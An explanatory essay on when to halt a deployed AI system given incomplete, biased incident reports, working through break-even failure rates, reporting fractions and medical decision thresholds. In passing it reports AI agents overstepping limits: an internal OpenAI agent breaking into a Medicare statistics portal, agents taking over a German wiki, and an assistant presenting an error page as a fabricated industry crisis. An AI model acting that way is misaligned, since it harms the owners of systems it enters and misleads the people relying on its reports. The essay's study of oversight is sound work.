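# When to halt a deployed AI system on incomplete and biased incident reports

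## From failures to incident reports to a decision to halt

Companies and regulators that oversee a deployed AI system learn of its failures mostly through incident reports, in which users, employees or the developer describe something that went wrong while the system was running. They must use these reports to decide whether to leave the system on or switch it off. Regulators of medicines, aircraft and cars have worked from such reports for decades and know the difficulties. People report only some failures, some reports are mistaken, and switching off a sound system does a different amount of damage from leaving a bad one running.

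Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. An agent is a program that carries out a task on its own. This one is built around a language model, and it reads each invoice, checks it against the order and releases the money. After a million invoices, the company has ten incident reports on file, each about money that went to the wrong place. The operator has to decide whether to switch the agent off.

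After a halt, somebody still has to pay the suppliers. The *fallback* is whatever then replaces the system: a human, an older system or, for services people can live without, nothing. In this company, the fallback is a team of clerks with older software. They cost $1 more per invoice than the agent, and they also send money to the wrong place, 10 times per million invoices. Each failure, by the agent or the clerks, costs $50,000. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

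The agent has ten incident reports per million invoices, and the clerks have ten failures per million. Because the agent's figure counts reports rather than failures, the two rates don't show that the agent is as reliable as the clerks, or that it should stay because it is a dollar cheaper.

An *exposure* is one opportunity to fail, such as a task, a mile driven or a vaccine dose. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) borrows the idea from epidemiology and defines exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur". The *failure rate* is the number of true failures, reported or not, per exposure. The *break-even failure rate* is the rate at which continuing with the agent and switching to the clerks would cost the same, and it depends only on the costs. An operator makes a *false halt* by switching off a system whose failure rate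 is below break-even, and a *missed halt* by keeping a system running when its failure rate is above break-even.

### How a failure becomes a count

Suppose the agent pays a forged invoice, sending $50,000 to a stranger. This payment appears among the ten reports only if someone notices it, traces it to the agent and files a report, and whoever keeps the tally records that report as one event.

Noticing a failure is already hard. The payment looks like every other payment, the books balance, and nobody asks questions until the real supplier wants its money. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used a newer AI model to look for unnoticed failures in 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model marked about 63,000 conversations as failures of some kind. In 79% of those the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong, in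 12% the failure was visible, and 9% were mixed. The 79% should be read with care, because in most of the conversations the user wrote only one message and so had no chance to complain. Among longer conversations the invisible share was still 50%. Potts and Sudhof also had four recent models answer 2,000 of the old prompts and found far fewer failures, again mostly invisible. But these were single exchanges with no user reply, so almost any failure would probably have counted as invisible.

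An unattended agent's output can also hide errors. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 silent failures in a personal-assistant system that Wu runs himself. In one, a logging bug saved an error page where the system expected news items, and the language model turned the error text into a confident report on an industry crisis that had never happened. All the automated tests passed. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and a person reading the output caught roughly 70% of them. The collection includes only failures that stayed silent for a time and were eventually found, so it can't be used to estimate how often failures are silent. But it shows that a dashboard with no errors is weak evidence of a low failure rate.

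Someone must then attribute the failure to the AI system. The clerk who discovers the missing $50,000 may blame the forger, or the colleague who set up the supplier's record, and never think of the agent. People who have all the facts can still disagree about the cause. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon's cloud division had a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 after engineers let the company's AI coding tool make changes to a system. Amazon calls it user error. According to Fortune (2026), an internal Amazon document first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. Whether the December outage is recorded as an AI failure depends on who writes the report. Outsiders can rarely settle such a question because, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points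 out, public incident databases lack the activity logs, system details and tool information that a causal analysis needs.

Misattribution can also produce a *false report*, which is a counted report that does not correspond to a failure caused by the system. For example, a supplier might mistype its own account number and blame the agent. Some reporting rules include such cases by design. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires makers and operators of automated vehicles to report any sufficiently serious crash in which the automation was in use within 30 seconds of the impact, regardless of fault. If a human driver rear-ends an automated car at a red light and someone goes to hospital, the crash must be reported. This is sensible for a regulator that wants to hear about everything and investigate afterwards, but anyone who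 reads the total as a count of failures will overestimate them.

Somebody then has to file the report. The clerk who gets the money back from the bank may see no point in filing one, and the manager who bought the agent may prefer that nobody does. Voluntary systems tend to miss incidents for reasons like these, so Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, want AI developers to be required to report severe events. They would keep the requirement narrow at first, because broad criteria bring in many low-quality reports. A measure that catches more true failures can easily bring in more false reports as well.

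The developer usually knows most about how a deployed AI system performs. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) notes that private companies hold most of this information. What they pass on depends on how they classify an event. In spring 2026, agents at OpenAI took over a dormant German wiki site, and the company knew but did not disclose it. OpenAI later explained that the episode had not amounted to a security incident, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. In September, OpenAI released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and began publishing cases of models behaving in unexpected or concerning ways, starting with six. NDTV also reports that OpenAI cautioned that the six are individual instances and do not show how often such behaviour occurs. That caution is right, because the total could be six or thousands.

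The last step is counting the incidents. In October 2025 the AI Incident Database, a public collection to which anyone can contribute, held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). Counting reports would have given more than four times the number of incidents. NHTSA has the same problem when several companies report one crash or one company sends updates, and it warned in an older summary that the number of reports "does not equate to the total number of incidents". An undetected duplicate inflates the count just as a false report does. The count can also be too low. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries for 2025, but a few of those described harm on a large scale, and they estimated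 that the 12 entries represented about 10,000 to 110,000 conversations.

Reporting delays also affect the tally. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI's security team had documented the event by 12 August and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September; agency staff saw the email the next day and began to check it on 14 September, 87 days after the failure. A tally that the agency drew up at the end of August would have shown zero. In general, the most recent exposures have had the least time to produce reports, so a system can appear to be improving when its latest failures have not yet been counted.

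The *reporting fraction*, *r*, is the share of true failures that end up as counted reports. A failure must pass every link to be counted, so the shares that pass each link multiply. If people notice half of the agent's bad payments, trace 80% of those to the agent and report half of what they have traced, then *r* = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. These shares are illustrative; measured reporting fractions vary enormously. With this *r*, ten true reports would stand for about 50 failures, five times as many as the clerks would have made. If three of the ten reports are false, the remaining seven stand for about 35. False reports raise the count and missing reports lower it, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

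The paying company at least knows its denominator, since it can count invoices. Regulators and researchers often cannot count theirs. NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive, so a company with more reported crashes may just have more cars on the road. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue on this ground in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that exposure should be treated as part of the question, not as a later correction. The public record for AI agents is even less useful for estimating a rate. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed agent failures, draws its largest block of records from a single research site and explicitly warns that none of its counts estimates how often agents fail.

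### Noise and bias

Even if every failure led to exactly one correct report, the number of reports would still vary by chance. When a system has many opportunities to fail and a tiny, independent chance of failing at each, the number of failures follows the *Poisson distribution*, which depends only on the average. If the average is 10 failures per million tasks, a given million tasks will have exactly 10 failures only about one time in eight, and between 5 and 15 about 92% of the time. The typical spread (the standard deviation) is the square root of the average, so a little over 3 here.

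The Poisson distribution is the usual place to start, and it describes rare, independent failures well. When failures arrive in clumps, their counts vary more than the Poisson distribution allows. For example, a faulty software update can spoil hundreds of payments in one afternoon.

Scatter of this kind is *noise*, and more data shrink it relative to the average. Over 100 million tasks the same agent would fail about 1,000 times, give or take 32, an uncertainty of 3% compared with 32% over one million tasks. *Bias* is error that more data do not reduce. Suppose that *r* is 0.2, that there are no false reports, and that the agent really fails 50 times per million tasks. An analyst who assumes that every report is a real failure and that every failure is reported will calculate, from ten reports in the first million tasks, a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 18 failures per million.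 After 100 million tasks and 1,000 reports, the interval runs from 9.4 to 10.6. Both intervals are far below the true rate, and the second is more persuasive because it rests on a hundred times more data. Lin and colleagues make the general point that additional data help only when they reduce uncertainty about how the observations relate to the claim.

Watching the trend in reports partly avoids the problem of bias. If the reporting fraction *r* holds steady and false reports are few, a doubling of reports per task means a doubling of failures per task, whatever the value of *r*. Mengesha and colleagues build their method on this, and it is a good way to tell whether a harm is growing. But to decide whether to halt, the operator has to compare the agent's failure rate with the clerks', which requires an estimate of *r*. The reporting fraction can also change, since a newspaper story can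 set people looking for failures they would have ignored a month earlier. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses Google search volumes as one signal for separating such bursts of attention from a real change in risk.

### Three meanings of "threshold"

Disputes about when to halt a system are often confused because participants use "threshold" for quantities measured in different units.

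One of these is the break-even failure rate, in failures per task, above which the fallback is the better choice. In the payment example it depends only on the $50,000, the extra dollar and the clerks' own ten failures per million. Reporting does not affect it, and an operator who knew of every failure would still need it.

No operator knows the true failure rate, so the operator also has to decide how confident to be, expressed as a probability, that the rate is above break-even before halting. This threshold depends on how bad a false halt would be compared with a missed one. If a missed halt would be ruinous and a false halt only a nuisance, a modest suspicion is enough. Someone who insists on "proof" before a halt sets the threshold close to 1, often without asking whether the consequences justify it.

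The quantity an operator can write into a procedure is the *alarm count*, the number of reports, for a given number of exposures, at which the rule calls for a halt. It is the only one of these quantities that can be compared directly with the reports on file, and the only one that has to change when reporting changes. If the company offers its clerks a reward for every bad payment they find, *r* goes up and the alarm count should go up with it, even though the agent is no better or worse and the break-even failure rate and required degree of belief have not changed.

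Confusing the break-even failure rate with the alarm count can delay a halt for too long. An operator may correctly work out how many failures per million tasks would justify a halt, and then wait for that many reports. This assumes that every failure is reported (*r* = 1) and that no report is false. If *r* is actually 0.2, the agent will on average be failing at five times the break-even rate by the time the alarm goes off. Ten reports per million tasks can therefore be well below the break-even failure rate and still be more than enough reason to halt.

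## How unequal costs set the failure rate worth halting for

### The treatment threshold in medicine

Doctors face a decision much like the operator's when they are unsure whether a patient has a disease. Treating a healthy patient does a different amount of harm from leaving a sick one untreated. *The threshold model revisited* describes the classic model of this decision, developed by two physicians, Pauker and Kassirer. The model finds the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have equal expected results. Above that probability, the doctor should treat.

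The derivation takes two lines. Let *p* be the probability that the patient is sick. Treating is a mistake only if the patient is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false positive. Not treating is a mistake only if the patient is sick, so its expected cost is *p* × the cost of a false negative. Setting the two equal and solving for *p* gives

treatment threshold = cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative).

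*Decision curve analysis revisited* has the same formula, with the costs written as a loss and a forgone profit. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs. If a false negative is nine times as bad as a false positive, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%.

Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, illustrate this with biopsies for prostate cancer. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%, and accepts nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found. A patient with young children might want a lower threshold, and an older patient who dreads the procedure might want a higher one. The threshold also depends on how well the treatment works. Suppose a drug gives 1% of patients a side effect as bad as a heart attack. If it prevents a tenth of heart attacks,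 it is worth taking when a patient's risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If it prevents a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%.

A clinic applies the same test to hundreds of patients, and *net benefit* measures how well such a policy does. Vickers and Elkin introduced it in 2006 as part of decision curve analysis, a method for judging whether a test is worth using. Net benefit credits a policy with each sick patient it picks out and charges it for each healthy one, at an exchange rate set by the threshold:

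net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × odds at the threshold.

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients that the test flags, specificity is the share of healthy patients that it clears, and prevalence is the share of patients who are sick. In an invented example from Vickers and colleagues, the prevalence of dangerous cancer among the men is 10%, and the test has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%. At a threshold of 10%, the odds are 1 to 9, so the net benefit is 0.04 − 0.09 ÷ 9 = 0.03. This is equivalent to finding three cancers per hundred men with no unnecessary biopsies. Giving every man a biopsy finds all ten cancers per hundred men, but the net benefit is 0.10 − 0.90 ÷ 9 = 0, the same as if no one had a biopsy.

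A regulator responsible for many AI systems could score an alarm count in the same way, adding for each bad system it halts and subtracting for each sound one. An alarm count that halts every bad system can still be worthless if it also halts enough sound ones.

### The break-even rate for the payment agent

The payment agent can have any failure rate, unlike a patient, who either has the disease or doesn't. The damage grows with the failure rate, so the operator needs to work out the break-even rate.

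Per invoice, the agent costs its failure rate × $50,000. The clerks cost an extra $1, plus their own failure rate × $50,000. Setting these equal and dividing by the harm per failure gives

break-even failure rate = fallback failure rate + extra fallback cost per task ÷ harm per failure.

The clerks fail 10 times per million invoices, and using them costs an extra $1 per invoice in pay. At $50,000 per failure, that extra pay equals the cost of 20 failures per million invoices, so the agent's break-even rate is 30 failures per million. At that rate, the agent's failures cost $1.5 million per million invoices, the same as the clerks' $0.5 million in failures plus $1 million in extra pay.

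If each failure cost $500,000, the break-even rate would fall to 12 per million, and at $5,000 it would rise to 210. However costly a failure becomes, the break-even rate here never drops below 10 per million, because the clerks who would replace the agent also make mistakes. An operator who halts the agent at the first confirmed failure ignores those mistakes.

The formula also works when the fallback is to do nothing. The fallback's failure rate is then zero, and its extra cost is the value of the work that no longer gets done. The example leaves out any one-off cost of switching, which can be included by spreading it over the tasks that the decision covers. If moving the work to the clerks cost $1 million and the decision covered ten million invoices, the switch would add ten cents per invoice and raise the break-even rate to 32.

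A regulator who watches only incident counts will miss the extra dollar per invoice. Proposition 5 of *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026), a paper on regulating AI by how people use it, shows the consequence for a system that fails at rate *p*₁ and has a fallback that fails at a lower rate *p*f but costs an extra *f* per task, measured in units of the harm from one failure. Withdrawing the system avoids *p*₁ − *p*f failures per task, so any measure that rises with failures and ignores the cost of the fallback will favour withdrawal, however large *f* is. But keeping the system gives the lower total loss once *f* exceeds *p*₁ − *p*f. This is the break-even formula rearranged, with *f* equal to 20 per million for the payment agent.

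Suppose the agent fails 25 times per million invoices. Replacing it with the clerks would cut failures by 60% and look like a success in any incident database, but it would cost $1 million in pay to prevent $750,000 in harm. deVadoss illustrates the same effect with 2,000 simulated runs, in which a system's failure rate jumps from 2% to 20% and a monitor then hands the work to a fallback that fails 1% of the time. The handover cut average failures per run from 220 to 41. It reduced total loss when using the fallback added a loss of 0.15 of a failure per task, but increased total loss when it added 0.20. Algebraically, the break-even point is 0.19. The simulation only illustrates the algebra and did not involve a deployed system.

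The proposition assumes that the fallback fails less often than the system. A database that records only AI incidents leaves out the clerks' mistakes, so its count falls to zero after a halt even if the clerks fail twice as often as the agent did.

### Why the expected rate is enough

In practice, the operator knows only a range of possible failure rates. When losses are proportional to failures, the operator needs to compare only the probability-weighted average of those rates with the break-even rate.

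Suppose the operator thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent fails 15 times per million invoices and a 10% chance that it fails 200 times. The expected rate is 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 200 = 33.5 per million. The agent's failure rate is probably below break-even, but the operator should still halt it, because keeping it on costs an average of $1.675 million per million invoices, while the clerks cost $1.5 million. Now suppose the bad case is 115 failures rather than 200. The expected rate falls to 25 and the average cost to $1.25 million, so the operator should keep the agent on. The chance that the failure rate is above break-even is 10% in both cases, so the operator can't decide from that chance alone.

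A cautious operator who compares break-even with a pessimistic estimate of the failure rate, such as the top of a 95% confidence interval, counts the same concern twice, because the break-even figure of 30 already accounts for the harm of a failure and the cost of the clerks. Suppose, for simplicity, that the company hears of every failure and has seen 20 in a million invoices. The 95% interval runs from about 12 to 31 per million. An operator who halts whenever the top of the interval passes 30 would switch the agent off, although at its likely rate of about 20 it saves the company roughly $500,000 per million invoices.

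Demanding proof of harm is the opposite mistake. If the operator halts only when the bottom of the interval is above 30, the agent stays on until it reaches 42 failures in a million invoices. By then it is probably costing about $600,000 more than the clerks would. So two operators with the same costs and data could halt at 20 failures or at 42, depending on which end of the interval they chose, and neither choice follows from the costs.

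Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues (2023) argue in *Decision curve analysis* that medical decisions need not wait for statistical significance. Someone who must catch one of two buses to reach a train should take the one that has been on time more often, even if the difference is not statistically significant. Unlike a scientist, who can postpone a conclusion, the traveller has to choose a bus. Similarly, an operator who waits for conclusive evidence before halting an AI system has decided to keep it running in the meantime.

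Waiting for a statistically significant result can require a very large amount of data. In one worked example, a model for choosing which men need a prostate biopsy spares 9 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men at a 10% threshold. Showing a significant benefit at a 7.5% threshold would take about 12,000 patients, and at 5% even 250,000 would probably be too few. Doctors would continue doing the unnecessary biopsies while the data were collected.

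Uncertainty still helps show when to gather more evidence. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) uses two thresholds for this reason. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats above the higher one, and in between orders a test and follows its result. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) proposes a similar rule for deciding whether to fix the problem, collect more data, monitor or do nothing when an AI system performs worse for one group of people than another. In simulations, the rule reduced the average cost of decisions by 19% compared with acting on the measured gap alone. For a deployed agent, the middle option may be an audit or a pause, and a pause can have a lower threshold than a lasting withdrawal.

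### When the system is either sound or bad

Sometimes the operator's uncertainty does resemble a diagnosis, as when a software update may have broken the part of the agent that reads account numbers. Suppose a broken agent fails 60 times per million invoices and a sound one fails 10 times. Over the next million invoices, halting a sound agent wastes $1 million, because the clerks would cost $1.5 million and the agent's failures only $0.5 million. Leaving a broken agent on wastes $1.5 million, because its failures would cost $3 million. The medical formula gives a threshold of 1 ÷ (1 + 1.5), or 40%, so the operator should halt if the update is more than 40% likely to have broken the agent.

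Using the expected failure rate gives the same answer. At a 40% chance of a fault, the expected rate is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 60 = 30 per million, which is the break-even rate. The two rules agree whenever losses are proportional to failures. A probability threshold is convenient when there are only two possibilities, but it depends on their failure rates. If a broken agent failed 110 times per million instead of 60, the threshold would be 20% instead of 40%.

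Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much testing an AI model needs before release by comparing a model that has an acceptable harm rate with one that has twice that rate. In a red-team evaluation, testers send the model prompts meant to provoke harmful output. Kaur asks how strongly a clean result, meaning no harmful output, supports the acceptable rate over the doubled one. If releasing an unsafe model is *L* times as bad as delaying release unnecessarily, the developer should release only when the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1 to *L*. The clean result must therefore reduce the prior odds that the model is unsafe to at most 1 ÷ (*L* × prior odds) of their original value.

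If a regulator thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay and starts from even odds, the clean result must be at most a hundredth as likely from the unsafe model as from the acceptable one to justify release. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 prompts if the unsafe model misbehaves on 1% of them, 9,204 if it misbehaves on 0.1%, and 92,097 if it misbehaves on 0.01%. At the clerks' failure rate of 10 per million, it takes 921,028. These figures assume that the prompts are independent, but real suites contain many near-copies, so in practice the numbers would be higher. The largest of the eight public test suites in Kaur's paper has 2,100 prompts, and testing on the scale required is rarely feasible before release. A busy deployed system reaches a million exposures in ordinary use, which is a good reason to use incident reports despite their faults.

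The ratio of 100 is hard to reconcile with the two harm rates, however. If losses are proportional to failures, a model that misbehaves on 1% of prompts does only twice the damage of one that misbehaves on 0.5%. The ratio could then be 100 only if the break-even rate were about 0.505%, almost exactly the acceptable rate of 0.5%. Anyone who chooses this ratio must believe either that the break-even rate is that low or that harm grows faster than the number of failures.

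### A stopping rule read as a cost ratio

Clinical trials have explicit halting rules, which people designing rules for AI systems might want to copy. *SCARLET (Supplemental Citicoline Administration to Reduce Lung injury Efficacy Trial)* (Pannu, Exline and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of the drug citicoline in hospital patients whose lungs are failing because of COVID-19. The trial plans to give each of three doses to 20 patients and a placebo to another 20. The investigators stop enrolling patients in a group and review the data if the probability that more than 25% of patients would suffer a serious adverse event exceeds 0.85.

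SCARLET starts from a *prior*, the probabilities assigned before any data arrive, that makes every event rate between 0 and 100% equally likely. If 4 of the first 9 patients have a serious event, the probability that the true rate exceeds 25% equals the chance of at most 4 successes in 10 tries that each succeed 25% of the time. That probability is 0.92, so enrolment stops. With 3 events it would be 0.78, and enrolment would continue. The investigators can therefore work from a short list of alarm counts: 4 events among 8 to 10 patients, 5 among 11 to 14, and so on up to 7 among 18 to 20.

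According to the treatment formula, a threshold of 0.85 is right when a false halt is 0.85 ÷ 0.15, or about 5.7, times as bad as a missed one. Taken literally, this threshold means the investigators would rather miss five dangerous doses than wrongly suspend one safe dose. That preference is strange because a suspension only leads to a review.

The literal reading is probably unfair to the trial's designers. Their prior treats every rate as equally likely, so the probability that the rate exceeds 25% is already 0.75 before anyone has received the drug. Raising it to 0.85 takes only modest evidence. The prior also implies an expected event rate of 50%, which nobody running the trial can believe, since Pannu and colleagues report that the literature contains no serious reactions to citicoline. The prior is there to make the calculation work, and a cut-off tied to it can't be translated directly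 into costs.

The 25% limit may also already reflect costs. If 25% were a true break-even rate, the investigators should suspend once the expected rate exceeds it. With SCARLET's prior, the expected rate is 27% after two events in nine patients, so they would suspend at two events rather than wait for four. Requiring 85% certainty as well would count the costs twice, this time in favour of continuing.

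Trial designers usually choose the cut-off by working out how often the rule would stop a trial at various true event rates. For example, SETS aHUS, a trial that took people with a rare kidney disease off the drug eculizumab, compared two possible event rates, 6% and 12%, and was to stop if the probability of the higher rate passed 0.80. The protocol, *Safety and impact of eculizumab withdrawal*, gives the chance of stopping as 10% if the true rate is 6%, 44% if it is 12%, and 93% if it is 24%. A designer can adjust the cut-off until these chances look acceptable without writing down how bad a false halt would be. In SETS aHUS, the judgement about harm entered through the choice of rates. The trial's results paper, *Eculizumab withdrawal and monitoring in atypical haemolytic uraemic syndrome (SETS aHUS)*, reports that the investigators consulted patients and carers on whether a 12% rate was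 acceptable.

The implied ratios vary widely from trial to trial. A pancreatic cancer trial, *A safety study of intraoperative radiation therapy following stereotactic body radiation therapy*, suspends enrolment at a probability of 0.70, which would make a false halt 2.3 times as bad as a missed one. A multiple sclerosis trial, *Efficacy and safety of venous angioplasty of the extracranial veins*, alerts its investigators at 0.90, a ratio of 9. The cut-offs can't be compared without accounting for the unacceptable event rates, 40% in the first trial and 4% in the second, and the priors, which also differ.

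Copying a number like 0.85 into a rule for AI systems would therefore be a mistake. In the example of the faulty update, the costs justify a halt once the chance of a fault reaches 40%. An operator who waited for 85% would leave the agent running until its expected failure rate reached about 52 per million invoices, well above the break-even rate of 30.

### Three objections to the sums

The break-even formula requires a price for each failure, but many harms, such as a leaked medical record or a wrongful arrest, have no obvious price. Often, though, the operator only needs to know whether the price is above or below some figure. Suppose the agent is expected to fail 50 times per million invoices, and clerks would prevent 40 of those failures for an extra $1 million, or $25,000 each. An operator who thinks a failure is worse than losing $25,000 should halt, and doesn't need an exact price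 to decide. An operator who keeps the agent running is implicitly pricing a failure below $25,000.

Decision analysts call such a figure a tipping point. Vickers and colleagues describe an analysis of steroids for pregnant women who have a respiratory infection and may give birth early. The researchers estimated a 22% risk of intensive care with steroids, and found that steroids would become the worse choice only if that risk reached 32%. The exact risk therefore mattered less than whether it could plausibly be that high.

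People can also compare harms without putting a money value on either. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors already do this by intuition. They may treat malaria when it is not very likely, because it kills quickly, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. A panel could similarly ask how many invoices delayed by a day would be as bad as one misdirected payment. Answers will vary from person to person, so it is better to test a range of them than to rely on one. There may also be harms that no saving can justify, such as breaking the law. Even then, the fallback's failures count, because replacing the agent with people who break the same law more often does not help.

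Catastrophic failures are a harder problem, but as long as losses simply add up, they can be included in the average harm and the expected-rate rule still holds. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the agent's failures empties an account holding $500 million, while the clerks never make such a mistake. This adds $50,000 to the average harm of an agent failure, doubling it to $100,000. The clerks still cost $1.5 million per million invoices in total, so break-even falls from 30 failures per million to 15.

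Comparing average losses is not enough if one loss could bankrupt the company, because two possible futures with the same average loss may not be equally bad. The operator can replace dollars with a scale on which ruin counts for more than the money lost, and choose the action with the lower expected cost on that scale. The spread of possible failure rates can then matter as well as the average, and extra caution is not double counting. But incident reports will hardly help to estimate the chance of ruin. At 20 failures per million invoices, a failure that empties the account occurs about once in 500 million invoices, so ten reports, or even a thousand, would probably include none. The operator has to estimate the chance some other way, for example by examining how much money the agent can move. A cap on each payment may be more useful than any alarm count.

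Finally, whoever decides whether to halt the system may not be the one who pays for its failures. Suppose the company's suppliers bear $40,000 of each $50,000 loss, whether the agent or a clerk caused it. The company loses only $10,000 per failure, so its private break-even rate is 10 + 100 = 110 per million, and it will keep running an agent that the company and its suppliers together would want to halt at 30. SCARLET has a similar split. According to Pannu and colleagues, the university has set aside no money to treat participants injured by the trial, so the participants or their insurers are billed.

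The person deciding can also be too quick to halt. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) models a clinic whose doctors can use AI to read cancer scans. In its invented figures, the AI raises the share of cancers found from 72.5% to 80% and produces fewer false alarms, so the value of the results rises from 0.18 to 0.40. But if the AI leads a doctor to miss a cancer that the doctor would otherwise have found, there is an 80% chance that someone discovers this, and the clinic faces blame and perhaps a lawsuit. If the AI finds a cancer that the doctor would have missed, there is only a 1% chance that anyone learns of it. With these consequences included, the clinic gets a value of 0.15 with the AI and 0.18 without it. A self-interested clinic would therefore switch the AI off, even though patients gain from it.

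Lehner and Yeo see the same pattern in the end of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi service. According to a September 2023 report, its taxis in San Francisco had 94% fewer at-fault accidents than human-driven ride-hail cars. About a week later, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which stopped and then dragged the person about 20 feet. California withdrew the company's licence, and General Motors took the taxis off the road everywhere. One accident is weak evidence about a failure rate, and Lehner and Yeo note that overall safety figures did not seem to influence the decision much, though they accept that the figures are open to debate.

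A regulator can correct for this by counting every cost, including those of the fallback, no matter who bears it. For the payment agent, that puts the break-even rate back at 30. If the company also had to compensate its suppliers in full, its private break-even rate would fall from 110 to 30, giving it its own reason to halt at the right point. Harm can still be unfairly distributed even with compensation. If all the agent's failures fell on a few small suppliers, a regulator could reasonably give their losses more weight, which would lower the break-even rate.

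## What incident reports miss, and what they wrongly include

The payment agent's break-even rate is 30 failures per million invoices, and the company has ten reports per million. To compare the two, the operator has to convert reports into failures. The *false-report rate* is the number of false reports per exposure, and

reported rate = reporting fraction × failure rate + false-report rate.

Under-reporting shrinks the failure rate by some factor. False reports are added on top, and they would arrive even if the agent never failed. Rearranging gives

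failure rate = (reported rate − false-report rate) ÷ reporting fraction.

With a reporting fraction of 0.2 and no false reports, ten reports per million imply an estimate of 50 failures, which is above break-even. If four of the ten reports are false, the estimate falls to 30, which is break-even. If five are false, it falls to 25, and the operator should keep the agent. Each false report that the operator takes as true adds five failures to the estimate, because the operator divides by 0.2. A smaller reporting fraction would make each false report add more, so checking reports matters more when people report fewer of the failures.

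### The correction for imperfect medical tests

Epidemiologists face the same problem when a test misses some infections and flags some healthy people. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, review the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The people who test positive are the infected people whom the test catches plus the healthy people whom it wrongly flags:

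share testing positive = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence).

Solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (share testing positive + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In incident reporting, each invoice corresponds to a patient and each report to a positive test. Sensitivity is the reporting fraction, and 1 − specificity is the chance that a correctly paid invoice produces a false report. Almost every invoice is paid correctly, so 1 − prevalence is very nearly 1, and the Rogan-Gladen formula reduces to the simpler one above. For the payment agent, the two formulas differ by less than a thousandth of a failure per million.

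Edwards and colleagues apply the correction to a survey in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. In a separate validation study, the rapid test had detected 208 of 221 infections and wrongly flagged 1 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate itself. Most of that uncertainty comes from the validation study having only 32 uninfected people. If the test had flagged none of them, the corrected prevalence would be 5.7%, and if it had flagged two, it would be below zero. A negative prevalence is impossible, and Edwards and colleagues take such a result as a sign that the assumed sensitivity and specificity do not fit the survey.

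Rare failures make specificity even harder to measure. A specificity of 99.999% means one false report for every 100,000 correct invoices, or ten per million, which would account for every report in the company's file. Measuring it directly would mean following hundreds of thousands of correct invoices to see which ones led to a report. It is easier to investigate the ten reports and count how many are false. This doesn't work for the reporting fraction, because the file doesn't include failures that nobody reported. Someone has to look for those separately or use a figure from elsewhere, which may not apply.

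### Measured reporting fractions

The best measurements come from vaccine safety. *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System* (2020) compared two American sources. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) is passive, so it relies on doctors, patients and manufacturers to send in reports. Researchers using the Vaccine Safety Datalink search the medical records of people enrolled with several health-care organisations, and know how many doses those people received. Dividing VAERS reports per dose by Datalink cases per dose estimates the reporting fraction. For example, 3 VAERS reports and 12 Datalink cases of an illness per ten million doses would give a fraction of 25%.

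The study covered anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction that usually starts within minutes or hours, and Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and weakness develops over days or weeks.

| Illness | Vaccine | Share of cases in VAERS |
|---|---|---|
| Anaphylaxis | Seasonal influenza | 13% |
| Anaphylaxis | Pneumococcal polysaccharide | 13–27% |
| Anaphylaxis | Chickenpox | 21% |
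| Anaphylaxis | Shingles (live vaccine) | 24% |
| Anaphylaxis | Human papillomavirus (HPV) | 24% |
| Anaphylaxis | Measles, mumps and rubella | 25% |
| Anaphylaxis | 2009 pandemic influenza | 76% |
| Guillain-Barré | 2012–13 seasonal influenza | 12% |
| Guillain-Barré | 2009 pandemic influenza | 15–55% |
| Guillain-Barré | HPV | 64% |

Earlier work had found that VAERS captured 47% of cases of intussusception (a folding of the bowel) after rotavirus vaccination and 68% of cases of paralytic polio caused by the oral polio vaccine.

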